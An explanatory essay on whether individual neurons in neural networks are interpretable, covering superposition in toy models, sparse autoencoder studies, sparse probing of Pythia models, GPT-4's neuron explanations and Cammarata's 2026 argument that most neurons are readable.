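In the new task the features range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each. A ReLU layer can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 of the absolute values exactly.

Elhage and colleagues found that each neuron represented one feature when features were dense, and that neurons encoded mixtures when features were very sparse. At intermediate sparsity, they found layers in which many neurons were pure and a few were highly polysemantic. The pure neurons tended to represent the most important features. They also found many neurons that had one "primary" feature with a large weight and one or more "secondary" features with smaller weights.

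*Toy Models of Superposition* traces some of the sharing of neurons between features to a pattern called asymmetric superposition. In the paper's example, a neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B. Its output weights are the reverse in size, 1/2 for A and 2 for B.

| Input | Activation | Added to A's output | Added to B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
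| B = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

A interferes strongly with B's output but is barely affected by B. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's output whenever A would raise it, so the total falls below zero and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

Suppose that positive values of A and negative values of B are equally common and never coincide. Every activation of the first neuron above 0.5 then comes from A, so the neuron's top examples have one clear theme. But four in five activations below 0.5 come from B, and the network uses these weak activations, multiplied by 2, to compute B's absolute value. The strong-activation claim is therefore true of this neuron, but the whole-range claim is false. The completeness claim is also false, because descriptions based on top examples would omit B.

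Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons in language models also seem to have a clear meaning when strongly active and other meanings at lower activations. They called the resemblance to the toy network's neurons "only suggestive", which seems right, because noise could also make a neuron's weak activations look mixed. But the toy network shows that ordinary training can produce such neurons without a softmax or LayerNorm.

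### Why some features share and others do not

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained these mixtures as the best way to divide a limited resource. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum includes the feature itself. Capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with feature i, and it falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. A feature that the network has dropped has a capacity of 0. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had called the same quantity "dimensionality".

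The smallest layer in which one feature has its own dimension while others share one has three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first feature is perpendicular to the other two, so its capacity is 1. The second has a capacity of 1/2, because the numerator of the fraction is 1 and the denominator is 0 + 1 + 1, and the third has the same capacity. The total is 2, the number of dimensions. Three features 120 degrees apart also have a total capacity of 2, but each has 2/3.

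If two features both have fractional capacity, and a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for the first than for the second, then moving some from the second to the first lowers the loss. In the best division, all features with fractional capacity must therefore have the same marginal benefit, meaning the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. A feature can have a higher marginal benefit only if it already has a whole dimension and can't use any more, and a lower one only if it has no capacity to take away.

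Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features, using fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input. Their formula gives the following optimum for four features in two dimensions, when each feature is active 10% of the time and is equally likely to be positive or negative:

| Importance | Capacity | Marginal benefit |
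|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |

Sharing occurs only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra unit of capacity helped more than the last, it would be best to give some features full capacity and the others none. In this network, returns diminish when the kurtosis of the features is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature whose mean is 0 and variance is 1, and it is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. For the features in the table, it is 1.8 divided by the density, so sharing can occur only at densities below 0.6. The threshold of 3 depends on the squaring task and would not apply to every network.

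### Opposed pairs and the two poles of a neuron

The three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) work in a layer whose dimensions can be negative, but a ReLU neuron cannot represent both features in the opposed pair. The third feature would make the second neuron's input negative, so the neuron would output zero, as if no feature were present. The binary code that Elhage and colleagues found avoids this problem by using (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are the same three directions rotated by 45 degrees and scaled up. Every feature now makes at least one neuron positive, but both neurons become polysemantic.

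A SwiGLU neuron can represent a pair of features, one on each pole. The layer then represents three features in two dimensions, and each pole it uses represents a single feature at all levels of activation. The strong-activation, whole-range and completeness claims can therefore all be true of a layer in superposition. The paired features still interfere, because they cancel when they occur together.

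Each neuron has two poles, so a layer can have at most twice as many features as neurons if each feature is to have its own pole. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that limit is 28,672 features. With more than that, some pole must respond to at least two features.

It is unclear whether training would favour such pairs in a network with smooth activation functions. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often settle at exactly half a dimension each, because an opposed pair has a dimension to itself and does not interfere with other features. Scherlis and colleagues found no such preference in their network, where the features that share dimensions all overlap in one large group and would affect many neurons however the axes were rotated. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, an MIT course project, repeated the original experiment with six activation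 functions, and features settled at half a dimension each only with ReLU. With SiLU, a hidden dimension usually held at most two features, one of them dominant, and more features had a dimension to themselves at low density than with ReLU. But the project changed only the output activation function and left the hidden layer linear, so its results are more about how a network recovers features than how neurons represent them.

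### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

In all these networks, features share neurons because there are too few dimensions. They can also share neurons by chance, as *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) explains. The network in that paper resembles the first one above, but it has at least as many hidden neurons as features and is trained with an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the total size of the activations.

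Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until the feature is left with one neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

Two features may start with their largest weights on the same neuron. With m neurons, any given pair has a 1/m chance of this. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one has to move to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the final ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart and they share the neuron permanently. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the pairs that start on the same neuron have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should become polysemantic.

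Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula well. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, and about 4 out of 4,096. The expected number falls to one at about 16,000 neurons. To avoid adding so many neurons, Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will specialise. They did not test this.

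The result may depend heavily on the training data, in which each input contains exactly one feature. An opposed pair causes errors only when both features are present, so it causes none in this data. If features sometimes occurred together, training would favor separating them. Lecomte and colleagues reply that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but they did not measure how much co-occurrence would undo the effect. The L1 penalty is also uncommon in real networks, although Lecomte and colleagues report in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) also found that the starting biases of a toy network affect how monosemantic it becomes.

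If this happens in language models, some neurons would have unrelated meanings at their two poles even in layers with plenty of room.

### What mathematicians have proved

The toy experiments show what networks learn in a few small cases. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a limit on how many features can be active at once before a network of the first kind fails to distinguish them. To simplify the problem, the paper makes every feature either 0 or 1 and requires only that the output be positive for active features and zero for the others.

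Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, with directions chosen so that every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7 or −1/7. When k features are active, the overlaps can in the worst case raise the reading for an inactive feature to k/7 and lower the reading for an active one to 1 − (k − 1)/7. With three active features, these readings are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold between them separates active features from inactive ones. With four, both are 4/7 and the method can fail. It still works perfectly on one of their inputs with six active features, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

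In general, with d dimensions and n features, a network can always handle a number of active features that grows like the square root of d. If the active features are random, it can almost always handle a number that grows like d/log n, which is much larger when d is large. Shi and colleagues describe a related theorem by Garg and colleagues. Recovering the values of any k active features to a fixed accuracy with a single linear map takes roughly k² dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total number of features hardly matters and can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

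These theorems make superposition more plausible by showing that a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, and that the features can still be recovered reliably. They don't help determine whether neurons are readable, because they concern only the overlaps between directions, not how the directions line up with the neurons.

### Which predictions carry over to language models

Elhage and colleagues and Scherlis and colleagues chose to give their toy models fewer neurons than features, such as five neurons for ten features or 40 for 100. Their results therefore show what a network does when it has too few neurons, but cannot show that language models have too few. Elhage and colleagues thought that they probably do, because there seem to be so many things a language model could usefully represent.

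"Toy Models of Superposition" also suggests that many features of language are extremely sparse. The name of a slightly famous person, for example, presumably makes up fewer than one in a million tokens. If the table for ten features and five neurons applied directly to a language model, the model's features would be far sparser than those in the last row, and none of its neurons would be monosemantic. That does not fit well with the 2026 reports that most neurons have one main role.

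A very uneven distribution of importance could explain the discrepancy, but two toy models give conflicting results on whether it would. Both have six features in three dimensions. In Scherlis and colleagues' network, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others keeps a whole dimension no matter how sparse the features are. In Elhage and colleagues' network, a feature can be in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The toy models therefore give no consistent prediction about whether a language model's most important features should have their own neurons.

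Most of the results also assume that features occur independently, which is false of language. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that tended to occur together, the networks gave those features nearly perpendicular directions where possible, and placed overlaps between features that seldom co-occurred. Interference would then be rarer than the independent case suggests, and a researcher who looked at only one kind of text might see hardly any. When a network had too few dimensions to keep two correlated features nearly perpendicular, it merged them into a single direction. A neuron along that direction could look readable even though the network no longer represented the two features separately.

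Each feature in the toy models is a single direction by construction. Shi and colleagues review evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, and the capacity calculations cover neither case. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric arrangements would.

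Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition, a prediction that researchers could test on language models. These models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each token, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that sparse features could then have their own neurons with little extra computation. The model in which Tigges and colleagues found mostly readable neurons, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has this design, with about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters active on each token. Its neurons may therefore be more readable than those of a model that runs every neuron on every token. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether they use this design.

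## The case that readable neurons are only the visible part

Toy models could not settle whether language models have too few neurons, so in 2023 several groups began looking for shared neurons in trained networks. Many of the researchers concluded that reading neurons one at a time was the wrong approach.

On the strongest version of this view, some neurons are perfectly readable, but a layer represents far more features than it has readable neurons. The network uses these other features too, yet most of them can't be recognised from any single neuron. Reading every neuron would then reveal a biased sample of features, those common or important enough to get their own neurons. The completeness claim would be badly wrong even if the description of each neuron were accurate.

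### Untangling a layer of 512 neurons

The most detailed evidence comes from a very small language model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 8 billion samples of the MLP layer's activations. For each token, it approximates the list of 512 activations, x, as a sum:

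x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction of length 1, b is a constant vector, and each f is the activity of one feature on that token. The autoencoder computes the activities from x with a linear map followed by a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus an L1 penalty on the activities, which pushes most of them to zero. The researchers choose n, the number of features, which was 4,096 in their main dictionary (eight for every neuron) and 131,072 in their largest.

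Here, 512 numbers can determine 4,096 unknowns only if nearly all the unknowns are zero. One way to look for such a solution is a linear map with a ReLU, which is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layer. More powerful methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might extract features that the model itself cannot read.

The autoencoder receives only the activations, with no information about how the model uses them afterwards, so the researchers could use a feature's effect on the model's predictions as an independent check.

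### A feature for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When Bricken and colleagues held the feature at its highest observed value, the model generated text in Arabic script.

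No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script as the feature does. The researchers searched for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activate them most strongly, and found only one neuron, with one such example. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small fraction. The feature's direction has 27 entries with an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. Languages are good candidates for sharing neurons because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

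Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data from different random starting weights. Its dictionary contained an Arabic feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first model's Arabic feature. Features for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 passed similar tests. The closest neuron to the base64 feature correlated with it at only 0.18, although the one-layer SoLU model of 2022 had a base64 neuron. The same property can evidently have its own neuron in one network and share neurons with other properties in another.

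Sparse autoencoders find some recognisable features even in networks with random weights, so a feature's activations alone do not show that the model uses it. The effects of removing the Arabic feature and of holding it high are better evidence that this model has at least one hidden feature that matters to its predictions. We can't tell from these four features how common such features are, because Bricken and colleagues chose them for being easy to check with simple rules.

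### Grading the whole range of activation

To assess typical features and neurons, one of the researchers graded 162 of them without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Earlier judges had looked mainly at the examples with the highest activations. This time the researchers divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from each, and scored the intervals separately against one overall hypothesis. The score depended on the grader's confidence, how specific the hypothesis was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely.

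The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the grader could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12.

The SoLU judges had passed about 35% of ordinary neurons, and part of this difference must come from the stricter test. But weak activations probably don't explain a score of 0. Large activations are rare in ordinary text, so sampling from intervals of equal width gives them far more weight than random sampling would. Someone scoring a neuron with one clear theme at the top of its range should have been able to form some hypothesis, even if the weaker examples contradicted it. So even the strong-activation claim seems to be false for the typical neuron in this model.

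Bricken and colleagues also had Anthropic's model Claude describe features and neurons, then use the descriptions to guess which tokens each one would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The features were also less clean when weakly active. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the true one, and they acknowledge that some polysemanticity may remain in the features' low activations. The dictionary improves greatly on this model's neurons, but the whole-range claim does not hold for its features either.

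### Finding features with sparse probes

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found both readable neurons and superposition in models from the Pythia family. They tested for more than 100 features in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The smaller model in "Towards Monosemanticity" is not a good example of the two together because it had hardly any readable neurons.

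A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property of the text from a network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are limited to at most k neurons. To look for French, for example, they recorded a layer's activations on texts labelled by language and shortlisted the neurons whose average activations differed most between French and other texts. They trained a classifier on the shortlist, kept only the neurons with the largest weights, and trained again, repeating this until they had gone from 256 neurons to one. If a probe with one neuron still recognises French in new texts, that neuron is a candidate French neuron. If the probe needs several neurons, they may represent French jointly.

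The search turned up many context neurons, which respond to the kind of text a token is in. One fires on French, and another fires on the word "return" only when it appears in code written in Go. Setting a context neuron to zero raised the loss in its own context and left other contexts nearly unaffected. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

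These neurons seemed monosemantic, but Gurnee and colleagues stressed how hard that is to prove. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which could count as part of the same feature or as a second one. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no ordinary sample would contain it. A good probe score can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in running text. The rest were mostly section headings, which the test data barely included.

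### Word pairs in combinations of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. At first they found many neurons that picked out a phrase almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One of them fired on fragments of a few German words in 16 of its top 20 examples, so someone who read only those examples would have called it a German neuron.

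Three neurons in the same layer fired on "social security". Each also fired on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly. But adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

Nine neurons are enough to see how this can work. Arrange them in a square, assign a phrase to each row and each column, and assign six more to the diagonals, letting a diagonal that leaves one side re-enter at the other:

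| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The diagonals are 1-5-9, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7, 1-6-8 and 2-4-9. This brings the total to 12 phrases, each with three neurons, and no two phrases share more than one neuron. If each phrase raises its three neurons to 1, those neurons sum to 3 when the phrase is present and to at most 1 when another phrase is present instead. A threshold of 2 therefore identifies the phrase every time, even though every neuron responds to four phrases. In the same way, n neurons can represent up to about n²/6 phrases, or about 167,000 for 1,000 neurons. This is an upper limit, because a real layer would have to compute these responses from its input.

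The arrangement works because only one two-word phrase can end at any token, so the activations of two phrases never add together. The toy models also favoured superposition under this condition. But in this example, every neuron's strongest activations are as mixed as its weak ones, so looking at only the strongest would not reveal a clean primary meaning.

Probes alone could not have established superposition, because a probe that needs three neurons may have found a composite feature. For example, a network could represent a living female footballer with separate, readable neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer". Gurnee and colleagues' evidence of superposition is that the neurons for "social security" also respond to many unrelated phrases. Their result depends on the judgement that these phrases are unrelated, which later defenders of readable neurons dispute.

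Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence in the weights. In a simple construction for storing many phrases in few dimensions, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases so that a partial match doesn't activate them. This combination appeared mostly in about the first quarter of the layers.

The one-billion-parameter Pythia model contains both the Go neuron in layer 6 and neuron combinations for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3. This is direct evidence that one trained network can have readable neurons and superposition in different layers. It does not show that the same neuron has a clear meaning when strongly active and carries hidden features when weakly active, as the two-tier hypothesis for SoLU requires.

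### Missing curve detectors

Researchers had already closely studied some neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, including its curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at particular orientations. However, some orientations had no neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and found features for several of the missing orientations. Tests with artificial images of curves, drawn at many orientations and sizes, confirmed what the new features respond to.

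Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was the autoencoder's mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. In those, the third feature shrank and the single-curve features grew.

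This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate features. But it also means the decomposition depends on a penalty the researcher sets, and a stronger penalty does not necessarily produce a truer answer. Gorton described the work as a very early report and did not try to show systematically how common such cases are. The missing curve detectors are the stronger result because they extend a family of neurons whose function researchers already understood.

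### How few neurons GPT-4 could explain

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) measured readability across a whole model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

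Even the high scores overstated how well the explanations matched the neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 neurons that scored 0.8 or higher and tested 300 of them. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of those that activated it fitted the explanation. For instance, a neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

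The original scoring could easily miss such errors. It used ten passages per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation fails only on passages containing "2001", and five random passages almost never include one.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so the 50% figure tests whether a neuron is clean across its whole activation range. It would be low for a neuron that is clean only when strongly active. The 64% figure is harder to explain this way, because the neuron did not fire at all on the other 36%.

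They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as their explanations implied. For a neuron that supposedly represented years, they copied its activation from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had the predicted effects. But changing one neuron among 307,200 is a severe test, because a correctly described neuron could fail it if others carry the same information.

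### Small models and weak tools

Low scores can come from bad explanations as well as from unreadable neurons. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did, and that scores rose when better models wrote the explanations. The third of one per cent found with 2023 tools is therefore a lower limit on the share of neurons that have good short descriptions.

The age and size of the models matter too. Bricken and colleagues' model had only 512 neurons to handle everything from Korean text to web requests. If the toy models are a guide, such a severe shortage should leave few or no monosemantic neurons, regardless of what happens in a model with 459,000 neurons. Cammarata now attributes InceptionV1's unreadable late layers to the network's architecture and to weak tools, but the features Gorton found are in early layers.

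The reply about size has a limit, because neurons also did worse than features in a similar comparison on a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were much less interpretable than the features. For 82% of the features they tested in one dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

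The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Templeton and colleagues applied the autoencoder to the residual stream, to which every earlier neuron adds its output, so features there could easily combine the outputs of many readable neurons. The mismatch would also occur if superposition existed only in the residual stream, as Linsefors expects.

Researchers partly choose the number of features. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. When features far outnumber neurons, most features cannot have their own neuron, so we learn little about the network from finding that they lack one. This objection does not weaken the evidence for particular hidden features, such as the one for Arabic script, but the claim that most of what a layer represents is hidden lacks comparable support.

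It is also unclear how widely spread features could be useful. *Some additional SAE thoughts* points out that an MLP layer does its new computation in the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately, whereas the features found by autoencoders seem to be spread over many neurons. Suppose a feature raises each of 100 neurons' inputs by 0.1. A ReLU neuron whose input is already positive passes the 0.1 on unchanged, which the residual stream does anyway, and one whose input is below −0.1 ignores it. Only the few neurons with inputs between −0.1 and 0 do anything nonlinear with it.

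A feature spread over a few neurons avoids this problem because each neuron can respond sharply to it, as with "social security". The Arabic feature is somewhere in between. If it were spread evenly over all 512 neurons, every entry would be about 0.04, but 27 entries are at least 0.1.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A layer's neuron activations describe its output exactly. A sparse autoencoder only approximates it, and the L1 penalty makes some error almost inevitable. In Bricken and colleagues' model, replacing the MLP activations with the main dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%, but it had 256 features for every neuron.

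Bushnaq explains in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that percentages of this kind can make a poor approximation look good. Researchers often compare using an autoencoder in the residual stream with wiping out the stream, which nearly destroys the model. A reply to Bushnaq's post gives a plausible example in which the original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the autoencoder is 3, and the loss with nothing in the stream is 13. The autoencoder has recovered 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, yet the model's perplexity has risen from about 7 to 20. Bricken and colleagues' baseline removes only the MLP layer, so their figures are less inflated.

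Bushnaq prefers to ask how much computation it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the original does with an autoencoder inserted. By this measure, inserting a single autoencoder usually makes a model perform like one trained with only 1 to 10% of the original computation. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a result at the better end of that range, in which GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

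Some of the missing performance may come from features that the dictionary lacks. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set for Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take more computation than training the model had. About 65% of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. But *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates errors due to missing features from the autoencoder's other errors, so a larger dictionary would not necessarily remove the whole shortfall.

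A perfect reconstruction would not show which features are real, either. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford blog post, notes that more than one set of features can fit the same activations with no error and at the same level of sparsity. An arbitrary solution is less likely when models with different random starting weights agree, as they did on the Arabic feature.

Hidden features may still exist despite these failures, since an incomplete dictionary can contain real ones. But the failures weaken the argument for preferring dictionaries because they are more complete, since dictionaries, like short descriptions of neurons, leave out part of what a layer does.

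### The dictionary approach in 2026

The view that neurons are polysemantic shaped the tools researchers built. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used sparse autoencoders for the same reason as Bricken and colleagues, and many others followed. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap observed that most interpretability tools still used learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations, and that few used neurons.

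Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and described a new variety that averages over turns of a conversation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a critical survey, cites work from the same year that uses them to select training data and to make models refuse requests.

Anthropic has given lower priority to the larger goal of listing everything a model represents. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing networks into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of misbehaviour.

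Neurons are now a serious alternative to trained tools for such purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, without extra training. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. We would expect that gap if some of the relevant information were spread over many neurons. But training on labelled examples is also an advantage, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from superposition.

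## The case that most neurons were readable all along

The case for neurons starts with the evidence that led researchers away from them. Cammarata, who helped produce much of that evidence, studied neurons in image models at OpenAI and started the project in which GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others misread what they found.

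He describes superposition as a second principle of learning. Normally a network groups related things on one neuron, but a network that had run out of neurons would put unrelated things together because they happened not to interfere. Many such groupings would work about equally well, so knowing what shares a neuron would reveal almost nothing, and researchers would have to untangle the network before they could study it. His test for superposition is therefore whether unrelated things share a neuron. Under the geometric definition, a layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. The same network can meet one of these criteria but not the other.

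### The cat neuron and the car circuit

The best-known mixed neuron is in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 and fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Cammarata now attributes both responses to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron has a single meaning, and it looked mixed because researchers described its inputs as objects rather than shapes. It should then fire for a plain drawing of a V but not for a cat photographed from an angle that hides the V.

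The car circuit matters more because it was the example that introduced superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and published it with their co-authors the next year in *Zoom In*. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons would recover it.

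This explanation requires some later neuron to read the combination. Suppose a car raises each of three dog neurons by 0.4, while a dog raises only one of them, by 1. A later neuron that added up all three and fired above 1.1 would detect cars, since a car gives a total of 1.2 and a dog gives 1. Without such a neuron, the network could not use the three small responses to tell that a car was present. Cammarata now says that nothing reads the combination, and that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and composition. He never saw another circuit like it, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

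Losing its founding example weakens the case for superposition, but the case had other support by then. In language models, a probe could identify "social security" from three neurons that each respond to many phrases, though that does not show that the model's later neurons do the same. The Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model is a better candidate for the missing second example. No single neuron stood for Arabic script, yet removing the feature's direction from the neurons made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The weights after the neurons must therefore have been using the combination. Cammarata's answer to results from that model is that the model was very small.

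### How a neuron grows

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts out detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might find that it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" and conclude that it was polysemantic.

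The problem with this explanation is that chains of association can link almost anything. Suppose each theme has 50 others that a reasonable person would call related. Two steps, as in the "diy" example, would then reach up to 2,500 themes, and three steps up to 125,000. A researcher who looks for a connection after seeing a neuron's triggers will often find one, even if the triggers share the neuron by accident.

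Watching a neuron during training is a stronger test. If the neuron grew by generalizing, it should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself". In the toy network of Lecomte and colleagues, by contrast, two features share a neuron because both happened to start with their largest weights on it, so no linking step should appear. Cammarata and his colleagues first suggested recursive generalization in a 2021 paper, before he had watched any neurons grow. He has since watched some, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. It would help to know how often judges find equally good chains between triggers taken at random from different neurons.

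### Retraining InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons, which was one of the main reasons for thinking that networks were tangled. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable, and he describes it as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

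When he retrained the original architecture, the neurons in its deep layers were again hard to read. He followed the least readable ones he could find and saw them begin responding to related features rather than arbitrary ones. The two versions had the same capacity and were trained on the same images, so a shortage of neurons cannot by itself explain why only one was unreadable.

The result is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 categories, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons, enough for nearly every category to have its own. A language model has to handle far more things than it has neurons in a layer.

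Cammarata tested the idea of a shortage of neurons more directly by training versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found all of them broadly readable. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in smaller versions and was replaced by neurons for specific cars in larger ones. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises a similar experiment from later in the essay, in which layers that Cammarata restricted to very few neurons stayed interpretable instead of packing in unrelated concepts.

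These experiments are evidence against the idea that a crowded network must put unrelated things in the same neuron, but they don't show what happens to finer distinctions. A small network with only one car neuron might confuse different kinds of car, or it might still tell them apart by combining that neuron with others. Its accuracy within the car categories would show which, and that would help determine whether the layer is in superposition.

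### The audit of a language model

Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, in which he counts each pole of a neuron separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and in both dense and mixture-of-experts designs.

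Counting poles gives somewhat higher figures than counting neurons would. A neuron with unrelated functions at its two poles counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean, independently of each other, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both poles.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on how far into a neuron's weaker activations one looks. He says that including these mostly adds related things and seldom changes whether the neuron makes sense. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period.

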